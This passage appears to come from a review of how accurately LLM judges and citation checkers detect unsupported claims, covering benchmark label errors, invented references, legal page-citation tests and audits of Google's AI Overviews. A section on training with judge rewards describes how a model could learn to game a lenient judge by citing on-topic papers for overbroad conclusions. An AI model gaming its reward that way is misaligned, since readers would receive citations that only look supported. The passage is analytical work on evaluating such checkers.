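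On balance, these corrections changed labels from unsupported to supported. Another relabelling project shifted labels in the opposite direction. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined version and finds differences in 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no error. The refined version contains 3,540 new error marks, of which 39% are for unsupported generalisations, 25% for mistakes in numbers or logic, and 18% for inferences stated as fact. Some of these marks may reflect a stricter standard rather than errors the original annotators overlooked. Still, if annotators often miss generalisations, a detector that correctly flags one, such as "drug X relieves asthma", may be scored as wrong.

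Huang and Lane's analysis also points to faulty labels. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 errors that people had marked in the six collections. GPT-5.4 then classified the misses and attributed 64% of them to labelling mistakes, which would make about 16% of all the marks wrong. But nobody checked these classifications by hand, and one OpenAI model was in effect grading another. Among the misses that GPT-5.4 attributed to the detector, overgeneralisation was the most common type.

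Human review doesn't automatically solve this problem. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two older collections. Two people then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the final decision matched the models in 71% of cases from one collection and 87% from the other. The reviewers sided with the models most often when both had reported an error in a summary labelled faithful, confirming the error in 43 of 44 cases.

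However, the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote that counted the two reviewers, the two models and the original label equally. When both models disagreed with the original label, one reviewer's vote was therefore enough to overturn it. The review suggests that the old labels were too lenient, but the evidence would be stronger if the reviewers hadn't seen the models' answers.

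### Do annotators average?

Many datasets give each summary a single label, which should be "unfaithful" if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* presents correlational evidence that annotators are more lenient. Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored the sentences, and the paper compares each summary's label with its lowest sentence score and with its average. A better match with the average suggests that the annotators forgave isolated errors.

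The table shows the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| Collection | Summaries | Correlation with lowest score | Correlation with average | Judges favouring the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
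| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm affects the lowest score much more than the average. The paper calculates the error rate at which the comparison becomes invalid. The limit is 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% is acceptable for the other two collections. A person labelled 492 sentences to estimate the judges' error rates, and the estimates were all within the limits. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B on as many as 29%.

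A manual audit then looked for actual errors. It covered summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Collection | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Audited sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

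The percentages in the last column apply only to sentences that all five judges had rejected, not to all human labels, and the audit examined just 78 of those sentences. If these percentages hold for the other flagged summaries, roughly 30% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other contain an error of this kind, compared with under 2% in AggreFact-CNN. The true shares could be higher, because the audit would miss any error that even one judge accepted.

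The statistical evidence is clearest for HaluEval, but it's doubtful whether that result concerns human annotators. *Averaging Bias* treats HaluEval's labels as human, whereas Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator. Many of HaluEval's supposedly faithful summaries come from news websites, and some contain leftover menu text unrelated to the article. The audit shows that the labels are often wrong, but it doesn't show that a person read the summary and let an error pass.

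This leaves AggreFact-Other as the best evidence of averaging by people, but its annotators may have applied a different standard. An annotator who accepts true background information would approve many summaries that contain a sentence the judges reject, without averaging anything. The correlations can't distinguish this tolerance from a failure to notice errors.

The weak results for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that their labels are sound, either. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap between the two correlations was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule that passed any summary with at least half its sentences faithful. The paper also repeated the comparison within sentences, using two collections with human labels for each sentence. For every judge, the labels again matched the average of the claim scores better than the lowest one. Labelling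 sentences instead of whole summaries may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

### When a judge's explanation follows its verdict

An LLM judge's explanation may not settle such disputes, because the judge may have written it to justify a verdict it reached for other reasons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this *rationalisation bias*. They tested five open models as judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges compared two summaries of a document, each labelled as the work of either an LLM or an older kind of program. In most experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the label was the only important difference.

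In one test, the judges first saw the labels the wrong way round and then learned the correct ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped. A stricter procedure reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four headings, quoting the text that supports each note, and gives no verdict.
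2. The program locks the notes so that the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores the summaries using only the notes.
4. The program adds up the scores to produce the verdict.

The high rates partly reflect the choice of summaries. The paired summaries had no real difference, but without labels, judges using the ordinary prompt almost never called them equal, so any hint could change their choice. With the locked notes, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, which left fewer preferences to reverse. Labels might sway judges much less when a summary says "drug X improved lung function" and the source reports no change. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they didn't test judges on whether a source supports a claim.

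When the labels changed, the judge's explanation changed extensively even if its preference stayed the same. A well-argued explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge has read the source correctly. This is also a concern for the relabelling projects, because Atasoy and colleagues showed such explanations to their reviewers, and *Verifying the Verifiers* used the quality of the reasoning to choose which labels to re-examine. A quotation from the source is more useful because a reader can look it up.

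### What agreement with human labels measures

Even a perfect detector would score below 100% against imperfect labels. Suppose a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, and the wrong labels have nothing to do with the detector's own mistakes. If its true balanced accuracy is *B*, its measured score will be

0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*B* − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector will score 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will score 74%. Random label errors lower every detector's score but don't change the ranking, apart from chance differences.

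Systematic errors in the labels can change how detectors rank. If annotators tend to overlook generalisations, their labels will favour a detector that also overlooks them over one that catches them. Lenient labels also favour detectors that average their sentence scores. High agreement with the labels shows that a detector can reproduce the judgements of a particular group of people on similar texts. This is useful if those people were careful and applied the standard that the user needs, but high agreement doesn't establish either condition.

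Agreement between people has the same limitation, because two annotators can miss the same error, but it gives some protection against individual slips. For TRIVIA+, the collection with very long sources, Chen and colleagues found that trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. They suspect the length of the sources made the task unusually hard.

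Better labels are possible but expensive. Annotators can judge each claim separately and record the passage that supports or contradicts it, so that others can check the decision. Reviewers can work without seeing any model's verdict, and can recheck a random sample of undisputed labels. Most of the projects described here rechecked only disputed labels, so they can't show how many errors people and models both missed.

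## Can a model tell whether a cited source supports a claim?

Most of the tests described so far gave the detector the right source, but a program that checks citations often has to find the source first. It then has to determine whether the source exists, whether it is on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim. The table applies these three checks to four sources that a writer might cite for "drug X relieves asthma".

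| Cited source | Exists? | On topic? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper that a model made up | No | – | – |
| A real study of sourdough baking | Yes | No | No |
| The 12-week trial in Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| A large review that found drug X relieves asthma in all kinds of patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program that asks only the first two questions would accept the trial, although it doesn't support the claim.

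### Does the source exist?

Language models often invent references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for citations in 40 areas of computer science and found that 14% to 95% were invalid, depending on the model. Their program searches for each cited title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. It accepts a citation if the closest title it finds has a similarity above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In real papers, 0.4% of citations scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those the models wrote.

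This is largely a lookup task, because the program compares a reference with a record and doesn't need to understand the paper. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, define the test as a product over five fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year):

consistency = Π *I*(field matches the record)

Each *I* is 1 if the field matches, allowing for some differences such as a preprint's date, and 0 otherwise, so one wrong field fails the whole reference. The test doesn't involve reading the cited work, despite the paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?"

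The main difficulty is that no database is complete. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries. Without lookups, language models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of valid entries. Giving a model a lookup tool could raise this rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from about 13% to 43%, because models with such tools tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing.

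A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program checked every entry and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6. The system caught 99.0% of the bad entries, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

Artificial errors can also make a checker look better than it is. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on two collections of references, one with fake references they had generated and one taken from real manuscripts. It wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the first collection, but 48% of the 2,889 in the second. Their own search-based system had false alarm rates of 4% and 5%.

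People still have to check what these programs flag. When Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers, it flagged 2,530. A team of 16 took about a month to review the flagged citations and confirmed 739 of them (29%) as invalid.

### The right case but the wrong page

A lookup can't detect a real source that fails to support the claim. American legal writing offers a demanding test of this, because its citations often give an exact page. In "7 F.3d 357, 364", the case begins on page 357 of volume 7 of a series of law reports, and the support should be on page 364. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used this format to turn real citations into errors of three kinds:

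- **Easy:** a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited one.
- **Medium:** another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it.
- **Hard:** the case stays the same but the page number changes.

About 2,000 of the citations came from a collection of court opinions and 750 from a collection of briefs, which lawyers write to persuade a court. The briefs had no medium errors because that collection left out the preceding paragraphs. Verma used only citations offered as direct support for a legal statement.

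Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then answered yes or no to whether the citation was "on point" and gave a reason. Verma tested thirteen models, running GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning. The newest models date from early 2026.

Models caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. False alarm rates ranged from 4% to 44% for opinions and from 5% to 52% for briefs.

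The table shows the results for eight configurations. In each cell, the first figure comes from the ordinary prompt and the second from a stricter one that required support on the cited page.

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% | 80% → 89% | 51% → 59% |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% | 77% → 91% | 14% → 23% |
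| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 49% → 66% | 16% → 23% | 64% → 91% | 15% → 24% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% | 82% → 89% | 14% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% → 62% | 8% → 14% | 65% → 91% | 19% → 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 54% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 75% → 91% | 12% → 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% | 83% → 89% | 12% → 19% |

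With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o caught the most citations to the wrong page of an opinion, but it also rejected about a third of the valid citations. Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages and rejected the fewest valid citations. It may read legal text no worse than GPT-4o but have a higher threshold for rejecting a citation.

Small differences in the results for briefs mean little because that collection has at most 145 citations with page numbers, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The false alarm rates also cover valid citations without page numbers, so they don't measure how often a model rejected a correct page.

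### What reasoning and stricter instructions changed

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 11 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 18 points more in briefs, and its false alarm rates fell slightly. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

The stricter prompt required models to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page and that this page, rather than the case in general, supports the statement. Models were also told not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. The prompt included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Detection of wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs, while false alarm rates rose by 1 to 25 points.

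Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical but not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled, much better than Opus 4.6, which caught 23 percentage points more of the wrong pages in briefs while its false alarm rate rose by less than two points. The detection rate rose by more than the false alarm rate in 24 of the 28 comparisons (fourteen configurations on two kinds of document). Whether the extra detection is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common bad citations are.

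### Do models mistake a shared topic for support?

Verma attributes the missed pages to models accepting a citation when the page is on the right topic. In one example, a court quoted a lawsuit over bonds for a Trump casino as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", which appears on page 364. Verma changed the number to 371, a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said the page contained a sentence about context that does not appear there.

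In about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, it wrote in its explanation that the page expressly stated or directly supported something the page didn't. In 92% of the misses where the paragraph included a direct quotation, the quoted words weren't on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these, though it could also reject valid quotations that a lawyer had shortened or a scanner had garbled.

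Models caught hard errors less often than easy ones, which fits Verma's explanation, but wrong labels could account for some of the difference. Changing a page number doesn't guarantee that the new page fails to support the statement, since a court may repeat a point. Three legal analysts labelled a sample without seeing the intended answers and matched them 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. If every mismatch meant a wrong label, and the rate were the same for altered pages, a perfect model would score about 88% and 84%. Labelling errors therefore can't explain why no model exceeded 61% on opinions with the ordinary prompt. But the best models reached 83% on briefs, so wrong labels might account for nearly all of their apparent misses there.

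In the small human check, three analysts each labelled 23 citations from each collection. One analyst matched the intended answers only 77% of the time for opinions and 70% for briefs. The analysts could also read the whole case, while the models saw only the cited page. All three analysts labelled the same ten citations from briefs. Verma lists seven of these as medium errors, although the briefs had no medium errors, so it is unclear how many wrong pages in briefs the analysts checked.

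The models may also have relied on stored knowledge. Another miss involved a citation to *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, a Supreme Court case about age discrimination. GPT-5 confidently wrote that the cited page contained the rule that age must be the "but-for" cause of the employer's action. The case does establish that rule, but on a different page. GPT-5's description may have come from its training or from the paragraph it was checking. Similarly, LLM judges often accept true additions to a summary as if the source contained them.

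A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that a shared topic isn't enough to cause this failure. Verma replaced cited cases with closely related ones that the original cases had discussed and either criticised or set aside as different. Every configuration caught at least 68% of the replacements. The results suggest that these errors are easier to detect than wrong pages, although Verma suggests they may be harder. However, each set had fewer than 40 altered citations.

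Models therefore seem to do worst when the citation names the right case. They may be checking the statement against the case, which does support it, instead of against the page. The ordinary prompt made this mistake easier by asking several times about "the cited document", and the better results with the stricter prompt suggest that this wording caused some of the errors. Repeating the test with cases decided after a model's training would help show how many of the remaining errors come from stored knowledge.

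### Finding the passage and naming the error

Verma's models didn't have to search for anything. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave models tools to search legal databases and the web, and asked them to find errors in excerpts from legal briefs. They inserted most of the errors themselves. GPT-5 found 84% of all the errors, although only 41% of its flags were correct. Its detection rate varied by type:

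| Type of error | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms | 95% |
| Real case that doesn't support the statement | 83% |
| Wrong page | 53% |

GPT-5 did well on misquotations, probably because it could search the text of a case for the quoted words. The low figure for wrong pages is similar to Verma's, but its cause is partly different. About 20% of the court opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only from subscription services. Missing records also caused false alarms. The free database CourtListener had no match for 132 of the correct citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding.

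Results look better when the model receives the relevant passage and the subject is science. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including the more recent GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning. Each citing sentence came with the passage meant to support it. Annotators created the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones.

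With reasoning on, the models separated correct citations from incorrect ones with an average F1 score across the two classes of 92% to 97%. Extended reasoning added only 1.4 points on average, far less than it added for GPT-5.4 in Verma's test. But the published scores conflict. For the same predictions, the paper reports F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.86 on the "correct" label alone. Even with a perfect score on the other class, the average could not exceed 93%. The models were probably good at this task, but the reported averages may be too high.

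The collection is also easier than Verma's wrong pages. In 431 of the 949 incorrect citations, the passage contained nothing to support the claim, and models identified this kind of error much better than the others. When they had to choose among nine types of error and "correct", their average F1 was 47% to 60%. For overgeneralisation, the error in "drug X relieves asthma", it was 28% to 53%. A model could reject an overgeneralised citation and still choose the wrong label for it, so these low scores don't mean that models accepted such citations.

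Models have similar difficulty with legal answers. *GANDR* (2026) compares a model's verdicts with those of two people trained in law, using four labels: supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. The model and the people chose the same label only 46% of the time. They often agreed that the support was inadequate but disagreed about how. The model's judgement of whether a source adequately supports a claim may therefore be more reliable than its diagnosis of what is wrong.

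### A Taylor series with one wrong word

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) tests separately whether a source is on the same topic as a claim and whether it supports the claim. The team compiled a long report on 25 subjects, from Pokémon to black holes, with 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. They altered about 60% of the cited claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect or widening a conclusion. Eight LLM judges answered both questions about each pair, while a simple program tested whether the link worked.

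One altered claim describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point", and cites an online calculus textbook. The three checks give different results:

1. **Existence.** The link opens, so the citation passes.
2. **Relevance.** Leung and colleagues report that the page covers Taylor series, so it passes again.
3. **Support.** The source defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails.

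The mistake is easy to miss because a closely related object really is finite. The Taylor series of a function *f* around a point *a* is

*f*(*a*) + *f*′(*a*)(*x* − *a*) + *f*″(*a*)(*x* − *a*)²/2! + …

and it continues without end. If a mathematician stops after a few terms, the result is a Taylor polynomial, a finite sum that approximates the function near *a*. For the function *e*ˣ around zero, the first three terms are 1 + *x* + *x*²/2. At *x* = 1 they give 2.5, while the true value is about 2.718. The altered claim would be correct if it said "polynomial" instead of "series". A judge that matches topics would accept it, and so might one that remembers the polynomial.

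### Similar scores, different judges

Leung and colleagues compared the judges by F1, with *supported* as the positive class, so a judge scores high only if it accepts most of the supported claims and few of the others. The table also gives each judge's cost as a multiple of the cheapest judge's.

| Judge | F1 on support (95% interval) | F1 on relevance | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.87 | 49 |
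| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 (0.65–0.79) | 0.70 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 (0.66–0.78) | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 (0.64–0.77) | 0.75 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 (0.60–0.73) | 0.89 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 (0.59–0.75) | 0.82 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 (0.56–0.72) | 0.85 | 1 |

Leung and colleagues call the judges statistically indistinguishable because all the intervals for support overlap. But the intervals are wide, since only about 115 of the 624 claims counted as supported, so the overlap doesn't show that the judges are equally good. Every judge saw the same claims, so comparing their verdicts claim by claim might still reveal differences.

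Similar scores also hide very different habits. The counts below follow from the published F1 scores and error rates.

| Judge | F1 on support | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 94 of 115 (82%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 61 of 115 (53%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

GPT-5.4-mini is lenient, while GPT-OSS-120B is strict and rejects almost half of the good citations. Someone who wants to catch errors before publication would probably prefer the strict judge, and someone with little time to review flags might prefer the lenient one.

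The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as partial truths, and nearly all of the most obvious ones. Leung and colleagues infer that the main problem is that judges reject good citations. That fits the results for GPT-OSS-120B, but three judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, accepted more claims than were labelled as supported, so they must have wrongly accepted more claims than they wrongly rejected.

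All eight judges were stricter than the labels on relevance. They accepted 43% to 72% of the sources, while 79% were labelled relevant. Part of the reason is that the judges were also asked, in the relevance prompt, whether the source provided "supporting information". Some apparently rejected a source on the right topic because it didn't support the claim. This is the reverse of the mistake that Verma describes, and it shows how much the result of each check depends on keeping the questions of relevance and support separate.

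### Who decided the right answers?

Six LLMs first answered both questions for every pair. All six agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer confirmed these. The reviewer settled the other 378, of which 263 were about relevance and 115 about support.

Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges under test. GPT-5-mini scored highest for relevance and Opus 4.6 for support. This overlap gives them an advantage, because both had voted for every unanimous label. They could lose points on those decisions only by answering differently the second time.

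Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't drive their findings, citing the disputed decisions, where a person chose the label. GPT-5-mini still led on relevance in those decisions, but Opus 4.6's score on support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.78, the highest of all. Opus 4.6's lead may therefore partly reflect its role in making the labels. This objection weakens the main conclusion less, that a cheap judge can be about as good as an expensive one, because the overlap helped both a cheap model and the most expensive one.

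The labels also depend on a single reviewer, who could apparently see the LLMs' answers. If all six LLMs made the same mistake, the reviewer had little reason to check again. All the claims come from one report with deliberately planted errors, so the rates may not apply to ordinary citations.

### What a lenient judge would teach

Developers also use LLM judges to provide rewards in training. A model writes an answer with citations, a judge scores each citation, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. As a result, the model can pick up the judge's tendencies.

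At GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance rates, a supported claim would earn a reward 82% of the time and an unsupported one 14% of the time, so on average the reward still favours good citations. But a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it regularly accepts a certain kind of unsupported claim, a model that tries many answers can learn to produce more of them. For example, if a judge accepted "drug X relieves asthma" whenever the cited trial involved drug X and asthma, a model would learn to cite relevant papers for conclusions broader than those papers support.

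A strict judge creates a different problem. GPT-OSS-120B would withhold the reward from 47% of good citations, so the model being trained would learn less from each success. Leung and colleagues expect that it might hedge its claims or cite fewer sources. It might also copy its sources more closely, as GPT-2 did when human raters rewarded its summaries. Leung and colleagues didn't train a model with any of these judges, so the size of these effects is unknown.

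## How much does a passed source check establish?

How much a reader can rely on a claim that passes a source check depends on the checker's accuracy and on what share of claims lacked support before the check. Estimates of that share for search tools and research agents range from about 5% to more than 80%, depending on the tool, the questions and the method of counting.

### How often cited answers lack support

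Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by a version of its Gemini model, that appear above the search results with links to web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending search queries in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used an LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described the mission as looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

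The true rate could be lower, because the program didn't read social media pages or videos, and weather forecasts had often changed by the time it fetched the cited page. If the unread social media sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The rate could also be higher. Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which wrongly favoured the claim. Only 40 of those 100 verdicts were favourable, compared with 89% of all the verdicts. If the same proportion of all favourable verdicts (5%) were wrong, the unsupported share would be over 15%.

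Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much less support in overviews about health. In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. A small detector called HallOumi accepted only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. To measure its mistakes, two people judged 100 statements. HallOumi had flagged 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a detection rate *d* of 90.9%, but also 16 of the 67 they considered supported, a false alarm rate *f* of 23.9%. These rates allow a correction:

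unsupported share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (0.529 − 0.239) / (0.909 − 0.239) = 0.43

After correction, an estimated 43% of cited statements lacked support, with a 95% interval from 31% to 55%. The interval is wide mainly because it depends on only 100 human judgements.

In the earlier audit, by contrast, health had one of the best records of any subject, with only about 5% of claims unsupported. The gap is partly due to Agnoli and colleagues using long, detailed questions instead of popular searches. The two teams also defined support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages attached to that statement. The second rule is closer to what a reader needs when following a link. Another 20.8% of the statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation, so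 a program that checks citations would never examine them.

Research agents, which search the web repeatedly before writing a report, can do worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) two models could make. An LLM judge then compared each claim in the reports with its cited page.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
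|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues describe this as an average fall of about 42%. That figure is the average of two falls in support, 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. At every depth, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the sources were on topic, so a program that checked only those two things would have detected almost no problems.

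They suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. The method of counting may also have contributed, because the program applied a citation to all the sentences leading up to it, so an agent that cited less often in a longer report would appear less accurate. The tables also don't give the number of claims behind each percentage, and some of the percentages are consistent with samples of only a few dozen claims. The decline is probably too large to be due to chance alone, at least for GPT-5.4, but its exact size is uncertain.

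### What happens to 1,000 claims

The calculation below combines results from separate studies, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, as in the audit of AI Overviews, and that the checker catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 13% of supported ones, as GPT-5.4 did with wrong page numbers in Verma's court opinions.

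| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 66 | 44 | 110 |
| Supported claims | 116 | 774 | 890 |
| Total | 182 | 818 | 1,000 |

About 5% of the claims that pass the check are unsupported (44 of 818), down from 11% of all claims before the check. Only 36% of the flagged claims are unsupported (66 of 182), and the other 116 are false alarms.

The effect of a pass is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of unsupported claims for each supported one:

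odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

For this checker the multiplier is 0.40 / 0.87, or 0.46, so a pass roughly halves the odds that a claim is unsupported. A flag multiplies those odds by *d* / *f*, or 4.6, so it is stronger evidence than a pass, even though most of this checker's flags are wrong.

Wrong page numbers are unusually hard to detect. Verma's models caught at least 93% of citations to unrelated cases, so if all 110 errors in the example were of that kind, at most about 1% of the passed claims would be unsupported. Verma's stricter page-level prompt raised the share of errors GPT-5.4 caught to 73%, and the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged to 20%. At those rates, the unsupported share of passed claims in the example would fall to 4%, but only 31% of the flagged claims would actually be unsupported.

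The share of claims that were unsupported before the check matters even more. The next table varies only that share and keeps the checker at 60% and 13%.

| Origin of the starting rate | Unsupported before the check | Unsupported among passed claims | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, lowest estimate | 5.3% | 2.5% | 21% |
| AI Overviews, main estimate | 11% | 5.4% | 36% |
| Health overviews, corrected | 43% | 26% | 78% |
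| GPT-5.4 with up to 150 tool calls | 83% | 70% | 96% |

In the last row, a claim that passes is still more likely to be unsupported than supported. In the first row, most claims that pass are supported, but four out of five flags are false alarms. Similarly, only 29% of flags were correct in the GHOSTCITE search of published papers, where invalid references are rare.

Readers also tend to see whole answers instead of single claims. The median overview in the Google audit contained 12 claims. If 5.4% of passed claims were unsupported and the errors were spread evenly, an answer with 12 passed claims would have a 49% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The real chance is probably lower, because errors cluster. If 11% of all claims were unsupported and evenly spread, only about 25% of 12-claim overviews would have no unsupported claims, but Xu and colleagues found that 42%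 of all overviews had none.

### Adding a second checker

A second checker could look at the 818 claims that the first one passed. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose both checkers have the same rates, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same claims. The share of unsupported claims that both miss is

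(1 − *d*)² + *r* · *d*(1 − *d*)

The table applies this to the same 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported. It assumes that false alarms have the same correlation and that a claim fails if either checker flags it.

| Checkers | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 44 | 116 | 5.4% |
| Two, *r* = 0 | 18 | 216 | 2.5% |
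| Two, *r* = 0.5 | 31 | 166 | 4.1% |
| Two, *r* = 1 | 44 | 116 | 5.4% |

An independent second checker more than halves the number of missed errors but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, adding it doubles the amount of checking without changing the results.

LLM judges agree with one another a good deal. The six models that Leung and colleagues used to label citations had an average kappa of 0.67 on whether a source supported a claim, with individual pairs ranging from 0.54 to 0.83. These figures don't give a value for *r*, because two good judges also agree when both are right. But LLM judges share weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept true claims that the source doesn't support. If two judges both pass a true claim, the second verdict therefore adds little evidence that the source supports it.

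A second check is likely to add more if it works differently from the first. For example, prior knowledge of a famous court case can't distort the result of an automated search for exact words.

### Matching quotations exactly

A simple program can check a quotation. It ignores differences in spacing, line breaks and quotation marks, splits the quotation at each omission, and searches the source for the pieces in order. If a piece is missing, a person can check whether the quotation is wrong or the scanned text is damaged. In Verma's test, this check would have caught most of the misses that involved a direct quotation.

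A program can check an LLM judge the same way, by requiring it to quote the passage that supports each claim it passes and then searching the source for that passage. This would have exposed the sentence GPT-5 invented in the casino case without anyone reading the page.

A matching quotation proves only that the words appear in the source. A judge that wrongly passed the claim "drug X relieves asthma" could quote "those given drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms", which is in the source but supports a narrower claim. The quotation would still help a reader see the difference quickly.

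### Checking the paper instead of the abstract

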